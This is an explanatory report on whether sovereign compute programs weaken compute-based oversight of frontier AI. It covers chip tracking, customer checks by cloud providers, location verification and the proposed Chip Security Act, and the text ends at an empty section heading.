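# Would many sovereign compute programs undermine compute-based oversight of frontier AI?

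## How computing power became a means of overseeing AI

Compute-based oversight means overseeing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centers it needs. Governments have proposed or adopted three measures to do this: tracking advanced chips, requiring cloud companies to check their customers, and requiring AI developers to report large training runs. All three work best when a few private companies hold most of the hardware, because regulators then have few companies to deal with. Many governments now have sovereign compute programs, which are efforts to fund, own or secure AI computing capacity for national purposes. With such a program, regulators may have to oversee a state using measures designed with companies in mind.

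### Training, running and measuring AI models

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does well on its training data. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code, is called running it, or inference. One training run takes far more calculation than one answer. But popular models produce so many answers that running them takes up most AI computing power, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the starting point for much later work on the subject.

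"Compute" usually means the computing power used for AI, or the chips that supply it. An AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The compute used in a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Rules for large models usually apply from a threshold of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

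More compute has so far reliably produced more capable models. From 2010, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying or renting more chips. As a result, frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, came to depend on data centers with tens of thousands of chips.

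### Four properties that make compute a good handle

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is easier to govern than any of these, and gave four reasons.

Compute is detectable because large clusters need a grid connection and a large building, both of which leave traces. In a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like the one Amazon announced in 2023, the servers draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. It is harder to tell what a large data center is used for, since most of them do non-AI work.

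Computing power is excludable, which in economics means that its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has the chips can disconnect a user. Nobody can cut off access to a published idea in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Computing power can be measured, because an inspector can count chips and each type of chip has a known speed. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number formats common in training. If 20,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, a reasonable working assumption, they deliver 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can therefore estimate what its owner could train on it and how quickly.

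Finally, the supply chain for computing power is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper.

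*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian authorities could lose control of AI infrastructure, starts from this list. Most of the properties on it are the same regardless of the owner. A ministry's cluster draws as much power as Amazon's, and its chips mostly come from the same factories. Excludability is different because it benefits whoever holds the chips. A state with its own cluster can shut out foreign inspectors as well as unwanted users.

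Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some small, specialized models could do serious harm. Sastry and colleagues therefore treated compute as one of several tools for governing AI.

### The three instruments

Chip tracking requires companies that sell or hold AI chips to report each sale and transfer, and the chips' locations, to a register kept by a national authority or an international body. Location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, can back up these reports.

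Know-your-customer rules require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute and report suspicious ones to the government. Egan and Heim (2023) borrowed the idea from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A bill before the US Congress in February 2026 would require more such checks on foreigners who use American chips remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

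Under training-run reporting, developers must tell an authority about any model whose training exceeds a compute threshold, and may also have to report safety test results. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlined, the developer gives notice before training starts, and the cloud company confirms the notice before granting access to the chips.

That last arrangement depends heavily on the cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares the provider to an airline that checks passengers or a bank that checks clients. It can secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers declare, and cut off those who break the rules. Much of this already looks technically feasible. A provider can probably tell training from inference and estimate how much compute a job consumed from billing records and basic data on hardware use, without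 reading the customer's code. This information does not show what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

The scheme also assumes there are few large cloud providers. A developer could try to evade a compute threshold by splitting one training run among several providers, so that each one's share falls below it. Heim and colleagues thought this impractical. A new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is set just above the compute used for existing models, the developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and deceive them all.

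### Four kinds of sovereign program

Governments want their own compute for several reasons. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, listed national security, economic value, models that fit local languages and laws, and a stronger position in setting international rules. Governments also fear losing access to compute, and export controls have increased that fear. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds a less familiar motive. Cloud companies are useful to regulators because they can keep records and enforce rules, but these same roles can make governments uneasy about depending on them. If a private provider keeps the only records, the state cannot check them, and a provider that can enforce rules can also refuse a disputed government command.

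Building a data center at home does not guarantee control over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and separated two legal grounds for authority over them. A government can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies wherever they work. The nationality of the operator, the body that runs a data center or provides its cloud service, therefore matters as well as the location, and the origin of the chips matters too. Sovereign programs can be sorted along these lines into four kinds, though real projects often mix them.

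Saudi Arabia's Humain comes close to being both state-owned and state-run. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it started in May 2025 under the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and had 11 data centers under construction by July 2026. Humain buys its chips abroad, including 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so the US government has some control through export licenses before they ship. But where Humain runs the machines itself, there is no foreign operator that a foreign regulator could require to check customers.

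Some sovereign compute programs are funded by the state but run by domestic companies. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that India has spread 34,381 GPUs over 14 cloud providers under its IndiaAI Mission. In many other countries, a national telecom company does the work. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 countries where Nvidia has led or supported what it calls AI factories, ready-made data centers that local telecom operators often run. These programs still depend on foreign chips, and often on Nvidia's software. The operator answers mainly to its home regulator, which could still require it to check customers because the operator is at least formally separate from the ministry that pays.

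Programs located at home but run by a foreign company keep the most links. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud is a mixed case because it pairs the local firm Core42 with Microsoft. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes it as an attempt to keep governance and data local while using foreign technology. The foreign partner remains subject to its home government's law. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will contest in court any order to suspend their services, and Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that American authority still extends to the machines. The host government has authority too, so two regulators may make conflicting demands of one operator.

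Some sovereign compute programs, whoever operates them, are built on domestically designed chips. China is the clearest case. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes Chinese clouds running on Huawei's Ascend chips and others from Baidu. These programs don't need a US license for the finished chips, but the factories that make them need advanced manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its partners also restrict. Chinese firms also market "sovereign" systems abroad, including in Malaysia and Kenya. A government that buys one replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one, and US regulators can no longer control the sale.

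### Why some expect trouble and others do not

The worry is that state operators will break up the small set of private intermediaries on which oversight relies. Heim and colleagues raised an early form of this worry in 2024, when they named India, Britain and Japan as countries exploring sovereign compute and warned that growing self-reliance could lower interest in common international rules. In their analysis of private firms, a company that is both developer and operator gains from false reporting, and an independent check disappears. Whistleblower schemes or direct inspections might have to replace that check. A state that trains models on its own computers has the same conflict of interest, and it may also be the authority that receives the reports.

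Each additional large provider outside the scheme would also make it a little easier to split a training run or move it somewhere with laxer rules. The foreign-run programs keep the most legal links, but they may not stay foreign-run, and each operator that switches to local control or ownership would remove a link. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many countries now insist on full operational control of their clouds and that some demand majority local ownership.

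The opposing view is that state programs are few, public, slow and dependent on imported chips. Tanner and colleagues concluded that sovereignty over every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models, is structurally infeasible for almost any country. In Richardson and colleagues' sample, every AI project with known chips used American designs, and 12% of all projects had reportedly faced delays, cancellations or other serious obstacles. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer by holding up its Nvidia chips. State programs are also limited by their size. India has fewer than 2,500 GPUs per provider on average, and even if all were H100s, a cluster of that size would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the rate assumed above.

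On this view, dependence can become a tool of oversight. The United States and its allies could form a club and sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt common rules, much as access to American banking depends on following anti-money-laundering standards. Heim and colleagues discussed this option but warned that it could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the club kept its technical lead.

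The two sides are partly talking about different stages, before and after a chip is delivered. Dependence on imports gives the exporting government power before delivery. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* explains that after delivery the seller has no direct control over who gets the chip next, whereas a cloud company can keep checking a customer and withdraw access at any time. A state program can therefore rely entirely on Nvidia and still be opaque once it is running. The exporting government keeps some influence through the next order, but this helps oversight only if the government chooses to use it for that purpose. Recent US policy gives some reason to doubt that it would, since Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under license conditions that the Institute for Security and Technology considers difficult to audit and enforce.

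State programs are also not always fully public. Governments like to announce them, but Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment in their sample, and they warn that some states deliberately underreport their supercomputers.

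## Who owns and runs the world's AI computing capacity

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that they held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership became more concentrated in those two years even though governments were announcing sovereign programs.

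### How Epoch AI counts chips

Owners rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses earnings reports, analysts' research and press coverage to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have delivered, then divides them among buyers. Because chips differ in speed, it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion is imperfect because a chip's usefulness depends on the task.

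The published shares are medians from a statistical model, and some inputs are weak. For example, Epoch AI has little evidence on Oracle's purchases before 2025. It also defines ownership loosely, as control of the chips, and credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. This works quite well for studying oversight, because Microsoft is the company that could check the customer. But the estimates don't show which country a chip is in, and the China category covers all companies based there without separating out the Chinese state.

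The other 29% belongs to Chinese companies, AI developers such as xAI, research laboratories, ordinary businesses and neoclouds, which are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the most important owners after the hyperscalers. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, and there are at least dozens of others.

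State programs overlap with these groups. "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for computing investments that governments outside the United States support or facilitate in their national interest. Epoch AI estimates that they made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and says that companies appear to own most of the projects. Meinhardt and colleagues give a similar figure, about $30 billion or 14% of Nvidia's revenue, and cite a projection of $200 billion in the coming years. Both figures probably depend on Nvidia's own decisions about which sales to call sovereign, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate.

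State-backed projects probably made up at most 15% of new AI capacity outside China in 2025. That figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, and including them would lower it. If companies own more than half of the sovereign projects, states own less than 7.5% of the new capacity. The 7.5% figure is less certain because it depends on what counts as a company. Humain, which sits under Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, could be counted as either a company or part of the state.

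### Why Nvidia's sales look less concentrated

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025 because it had not finalized its figures for the next quarter. Nvidia has since reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. With growth that fast, one year of purchases could noticeably change the ownership shares.

Nvidia's customers are also more varied than one would expect from Epoch AI's 71%. Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of its data center products in the quarter to July 2026 and everyone else bought $40.3 billion, according to Chen (2026), in *Chart*, an article for the trade publication DIGITIMES. Hyperscalers therefore accounted for only 55% of sales. In a second article on the same day, Chen noted that sales to hyperscalers had doubled in a year but had grown more slowly than sales to everyone else. Nvidia's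 total data center revenue rose 117% over that year, so sales to everyone else must have risen by about 140%.

Both sets of figures can be right, because Nvidia's revenue leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, which Epoch AI includes. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 units of computing power, 55 of them to hyperscalers, and Google and Amazon install another 50 units (an invented figure) of their own chips. The hyperscalers then receive 105 of the 150 units, or 70%. This gap may narrow, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026 and would then own them itself.

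Epoch AI also measures the stock of chips accumulated over several years, which changes more slowly than quarterly sales. Even if the world's stock had doubled since 2025 and hyperscalers had received only 55% of the additions, their share would have fallen from 71% to 63%, its level in early 2024. The 55% assumption is low because it leaves out the chips hyperscalers design themselves.

Hyperscalers and leading AI developers also use some of the chips that Nvidia sells to other customers. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, and Meta and OpenAI rent from CoreWeave. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reprints the company's release, lists CoreWeave and Nebius alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle as early users of the newest Nvidia systems. According to the release, Anthropic's growing access to Nvidia chips comes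 through cloud providers.

Neoclouds still give regulators more companies to supervise, but they are private, and customer checks could apply to them much as they would to Amazon. A good part of the shift away from a handful of owners might therefore happen without governments building their own computing capacity.

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining growth comes from states, because Nvidia's category for non-hyperscalers mixes very different buyers. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the category covers sovereign projects, regional neoclouds, businesses and "air-gap" data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. Estrada (2026), in the Fortune article *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from ...*, reported these remarks as evidence that Nvidia no longer depends on four or five big customers. They are weaker evidence of a shift to states.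 If sovereign projects still made up 15% of Nvidia's sales in the July quarter, they would have brought in about $13 billion, or a third of the sales outside the hyperscalers.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

The company that runs a data center can be more useful to a regulator than the one that paid for it. The best public evidence on operators is the study of 775 non-US projects by Richardson and colleagues, two of whom work at the research organization RAND.

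The researchers searched for computing projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. For each country, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity about "sovereign" computing projects, in a question broad enough to cover supercomputers, clouds and deals with big companies. Where the answers were unclear, they used Google and industry databases. They took no facts from the AI-generated summaries and checked every entry by hand. They did not count a company as an operator if it only supplied money or hardware.

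Few projects disclose their chips, so the study uses investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity. The projects, some of which existed only as plans, total $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
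| Other foreign operator | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No known operator | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, so their projects are much larger than average. Domestic operators have a bigger share of the AI projects than of the whole sample, which fits with governments caring more about control when AI is involved. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some of the projects without a known operator may have been planned data centers whose operators had not yet been announced.

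Public projects, private projects and public-private partnerships appeared in the sample in similar numbers, and nearly all the supercomputers had some public ownership. The search question probably skewed the sample, because asking about "sovereign" projects is likely to turn up state-backed ones, and asking about partnerships with large companies is likely to turn up Microsoft and Amazon. The sample also includes little data on China, where presumably very few operators are American.

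Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, just before the largest sovereign programs began. Humain did not exist then, and OpenAI had not started its program of data center partnerships with governments. The study's figure for domestic operators may therefore already be too low.

### How far American legal authority could extend

Richardson and colleagues used their results to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim some legal authority over. They started with a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, which put 54% of capacity inside the United States. American law clearly applies there. For the other 46%, they counted the share that American companies operate:

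0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

The result is 76% of global capacity. Using the 56% share for AI projects instead gives 80%.

The calculation treats every project without a known operator as if no American company ran it. That is a cautious choice. Among projects whose operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the investment, and if the unknown ones followed the same pattern, the estimate would rise:

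0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.885

American companies probably make up a smaller share of the unknown operators than of the known ones, because a deal with Microsoft or Google usually comes with a press release.

A large shift to domestic operators would push the estimate the other way. If the American share outside the United States fell by half, from 48% to 24%, the total would be:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.24 = 0.65

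If American companies operated no AI computing capacity abroad, the US government's global reach would be 54%. For every ten percentage points of operator share that American companies lose abroad, that reach falls by fewer than five points. The estimate depends more on the share of computing capacity located in the United States than on who runs the rest. Sovereign programs could also lower the US share by building capacity faster than American companies do at home.

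The 54% is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, whose locations may not match those of AI chips. Given this and the thin data on China, the 76% is a rough guide at best, and Richardson and colleagues present it as an initial estimate.

### What authority over an operator is worth

Legal authority of this kind is weaker than readers may infer from the percentages. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. China has comparable laws for its own companies. In an investigation, such a demand could produce customer records or usage logs, which are needed for customer checks. But the act covers access to data and does not in itself allow the US government to license a data center, inspect it or stop a training run there.

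New legislation could add such duties for American operators abroad, but the host government might then forbid what US law requires. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate these claims country by country. They think that whether a claim leads to actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

Cloud companies have also started to sell products that limit foreign access. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three tiers, which leave foreign governments with different amounts of access.

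In the first, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their data. It may still be able to see the billing and usage records that can reveal a large training run.

In the second tier, a local company runs the cloud on American technology. France has two such ventures. The defense group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and two French firms built Bleu on Microsoft's. Putting a French company in charge is meant to block American demands for data. Only staff resident in the European Union run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but it gives less protection of this kind because Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries.

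Air-gapped clouds make up the last tier. Local staff with security clearance run them, mostly for defense and intelligence agencies, and many are secret. A foreign regulator would get very little from the vendor, because the vendor has no connection to the machines and can't monitor them.

Moving from the first tier to the second would lower the 76% estimate but would not necessarily weaken oversight. French regulators could require S3NS to check its customers, just as American regulators could require Google to check its own. Oversight weakens when the new authority is unwilling to use its power or runs the computer itself. The American share of operators is a poor measure of either condition.

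### Countries with and without AI chips

A government has a firmer basis for enforcing rules when data centers are on its own soil than when it relies on a company's nationality. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Australian National University, examines which governments host data centers. It lists the cloud regions of three large American and three large Chinese providers as of October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centers in one area, and customers choose which region their work runs in.

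The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered GPUs suited to AI. China had 27 of them, the United States 22, and all other countries together 52. Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions relied on the V100, a model from 2017.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the public cloud GPUs located there. "Compute North" countries have GPUs good enough to train advanced models. "Compute South" countries have older ones, which are more useful for running models that someone else has trained. Most countries have no public cloud GPUs and make up the "Compute Desert".

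US export controls partly explain why China had older chips, but not why most other countries did too. One of the ten experts the researchers interviewed assumed that new GPUs reach North America first and spread from there. Early demand in the United States may also have made it cheaper to keep building where large clusters already existed.

The census probably understates the American lead, because it counted cloud regions rather than chips, and interviewees generally agreed that American regions have more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere. It also left out Google's own chips, private clusters and government computers. Leaving out government computers matters most here, because a state could own a large machine and still count as part of the Compute Desert. Its data are old too. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates had no cloud regions with GPUs and Saudi Arabia had one, equipped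 with V100s. Humain has since bought thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are two generations newer than the A100.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the United States can regulate leading AI developers because they are American, and the European Union can do so because they want access to its market. Most other states have neither advantage, so data centers at home could be their first real means of enforcing rules on AI. A sovereign program might therefore create a regulator where there was none, a possibility that the usual worry about such programs tends to overlook. This argument is more convincing when a private company runs the program under local law than when a ministry runs it for itself. A Compute South country would also gain more say over how people use AI than over how developers train it.

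### Buying sovereignty from a vendor

Many programs that governments describe as sovereign rely largely on products from American vendors. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products give countries more control over data and local infrastructure, but often change the form of their dependence on the vendor without ending it. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to AMD or Intel. The most capable alternatives are mostly American as well.

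The effect of this dependence on oversight varies by product. Nvidia promises countries that they can own and run their systems independently, so it doesn't necessarily know who uses the chips it has delivered. OpenAI offers something closer to access to its models. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 projects under its "OpenAI for Countries" program by June 2026, about half of them connected to Stargate, its data center project. Partner governments can adapt OpenAI's models to local needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. If a Stargate data center only runs OpenAI's models, any duty to report their training would still fall on OpenAI, whoever owns the building. OpenAI can also withdraw, as it did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

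*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these sales to the 20th-century oil business in the Middle East. Western companies signed concessions that gave them exclusive rights to land, and presented the deals as partnerships in national development. Aramco, then an American company, called its work in Saudi Arabia an Arabian-American partnership and helped the monarchy with technology for communication, transport and administration. Nvidia now uses similar language about partnership and national leadership.

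In the 1970s, new contracts replaced the oil concessions and gave oil-producing states more formal ownership and control. But many of these states could not examine what the companies were doing, which could make their authority little more than a token. A government that owns a data center could be in the same position if a foreign vendor supplies the software and trains the staff. It might be unable to tell what its own machines were doing, or to report it to anyone else.

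The comparison has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues point out. Oil companies came for a resource that was already in the ground, whereas AI companies bring the product with them and say that any country can have it. Nationalization would also differ because a data center's chips, unlike oil, soon become outdated. In the Oxford census, the V100 was six years old and already two generations out of date. A state that seized a data center could shut out foreign operators and inspectors immediately, but after a few years it would need to buy from a vendor again or make competitive chips of its own.

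## Tracking chips when the buyer is a state

The United States does not yet have a register of who holds AI chips and where, so tracking them depends on separate records that factories, sellers, customs offices and data center operators keep for their own purposes. When a state buys the chips, the early records are usually clearer than they would be for a private buyer. The later records can be unavailable to outsiders, because the government that owns the chips also keeps those records.

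### From the factory to the scrapyard

TSMC usually makes Nvidia's chips and knows how many wafers it has processed for each customer, but that customer may not be the final user. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that wants stricter tracking, points out that TSMC came under investigation after some of its chips were found in Huawei's Ascend 910B processors. A state buyer changes little at the manufacturing stage, since TSMC doesn't need to know which country a chip will go to.

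Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies such as Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which build them into servers and sell the servers, sometimes through distributors. Each company records its own sale, so perhaps no firm knows the whole route. The commentary *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips ended up. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

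State orders are easier to track at the point of sale. A purchase like Humain's 18,000 Blackwell GPUs has a named buyer, takes months to negotiate and usually comes with an announcement, whereas a smuggler would prefer many small orders from little-known companies.

When US rules require an export license, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The application lists the buyer, the end user, the quantity and the intended use, so it is the closest thing to an official record of where a chip should be. The licensing process also lets the US government set conditions, as it has done with Gulf states. When no license is required, the main record is the one the seller keeps.

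During delivery, freight companies hold the shipping documents and the importing country's customs office records the arrival. If the importer is a private reseller, customs is a third party that could compare the shipment with the license. If the importer is a ministry, customs is part of the same government as the buyer, so a foreign regulator has less reason to rely on it, though its officers may still do their job properly.

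Once the servers are running, the operator keeps an inventory. The vendor may have a partial record from repairs, warranty claims and software updates. A commercial operator has to show lenders, insurers and auditors that its chips exist, so these outsiders want the inventory to be accurate. A defense ministry may classify its inventory and have its own staff do the repairs.

Records are weakest when chips change hands after installation. A company's sale of used servers produces an invoice and a payment, but a government can move servers from its science ministry to its armed forces without either. US export law treats a change of end user inside one country as an "in-country transfer", which can need a license just as the original export did, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can enforce that requirement only if it learns of the transfer.

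Disposal raises the same problem on a smaller scale. An owner can report chips as scrapped but pass them on instead, and a recycler's certificate may be the only evidence of what happened to them. Chips can stay in service for years, like the V100s in the Oxford census, so one chip can have several owners before anyone scraps it.

A regulator who can't inspect a data center can still use the number of chips sold to estimate how quickly the buyer could complete a large training run. If each of Humain's Blackwells counts as about 2.3 H100s, the order equals about 41,000 H100s, which would need about ten weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP at the 40% utilization rate assumed earlier. That is the minimum time for the whole program only if the regulator knows about all its chips, and every unrecorded transfer or purchase from another supplier makes the estimate less reliable.

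### Checking location by signal delay

Location verification could replace some of this paperwork with a measurement. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that another machine cannot reply in its place, and the server times the round trip.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 300 × *t* km there and back. The distance *d* between the server and the chip can be no more than half of that:

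*d* ≤ 150 km × *t*

A round trip of one millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A cautious regulator would use the higher figure, because part of the route might be a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

Suppose an operator has a license to run chips in Riyadh, where the trusted server is also located. If a chip replies to the server in 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 km, or within 400 km if the signal traveled entirely by fiber. The nearest part of China is about 3,000 km from Riyadh, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. It could still be in the wrong building in Riyadh, or even in Bahrain or Kuwait.

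If the reply takes 30 milliseconds instead, the limit rises to 4,500 km and the circle includes part of western China. But the chip may not have moved. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its reply all add delay, and the owner could add more on purpose. Delay can only increase the estimate, so the method gives only an upper limit on distance. A slow reply is a reason to repeat the test or send someone to check.

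Using several servers narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles at once. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method from a Washington think tank, found it much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls. Tampering with the chip or its software could defeat the method.

The method does not work for air-gapped facilities, such as the defense and intelligence clouds described earlier. An inspector could bring a trusted server into the building, but could count the chips in person instead.

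CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compared signal checks with other ways of locating chips, including video and mail inspections. CSET judged a central system of signal checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, to be the most robust and feasible option. The cost would be manageable but not trivial. CSET also warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It saw the main benefits as giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs.

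Both benefits are smaller when the owner is a state. If a reseller's chips stop responding, BIS can investigate and prosecutors may be able to charge someone, but if the chips belong to a ministry, the US government can complain or hold up the next order.

CSET recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. By that reasoning, a state-owned operator should not check its own chips, but many governments would find a foreign checker hard to accept.

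### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. A House version followed within a week. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment of a Supermicro cofounder the week before.

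The bill is now part of the final House text of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027, which a senior House Republican released on December 8, 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the text also includes two other chip bills and that Congress was on track to pass all three within days. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The House had not yet voted when the text came out, so the tracking rules were not yet law.

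The fullest public statement of the terms is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. The December text may differ in detail. The June version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow a reliable check on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Commerce Secretary names.

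The department could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and company. The bill names three: regular on-site audits, regular attestations that all the chips are accounted for, and signal checks. An attestation normally has to come from an American company or its subsidiary, which must certify that it continuously controls the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The Secretary can also accept attestations from another body that the Secretary considers reliable.

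These options suit some sovereign programs much better than others:

| Mechanism | Data center run by an American company | Run by a state, connected to outside networks | Run by a state, with no outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Works if the host country allows it | Works only if the state admits auditors | Works only if the state admits auditors |
| Attestation | Works | Needs the Secretary to accept the operator as reliable | Needs the Secretary to accept the operator as reliable |
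| Signal check | Works | Works if the state runs the software | Does not work |

A state that runs its own isolated data center therefore has to admit auditors or persuade Washington to accept its word. The bill leaves a good deal of room for the second outcome, because it directs the department to be flexible in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. It also lets the department vary the mechanisms, so an allied ministry could get easier terms than a reseller in the same city.

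The deadlines are fairly short. The department would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose rules and one year to finalize them. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, those dates would fall in late July, late September and the end of December 2027. The department would then review possible improvements annually for several years.

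Sovereign programs are buying chips in the meantime. The requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover chips that a state has already installed unless they change hands. A separate power partly fills this gap by letting the department verify the owner and location of chips already exported, keep a record of where they are and who uses them, and demand this information from anyone involved in their design, sale or distribution. Advocates of chip tracking want this kind of register, but the bill doesn't require the department to create one.

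The bill also exempts chips inside the United States, which had about 54% of the world's capacity by the estimate used earlier. A register based on the bill would cover other countries' state programs but not the US government's, which is unlikely to help persuade other governments to cooperate.

The bill's limited purpose matters even more for overseeing state programs. Its test is whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, so a ministry in Riyadh or Paris that keeps its chips at home passes, whatever it trains on them. Most worries about sovereign compute concern chips that are where their owners say they are. A regulator can learn from tracking these chips how much capacity a state has, but would need another method to find out how the state uses it.

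### Industry objections and the Commerce Department's own rules

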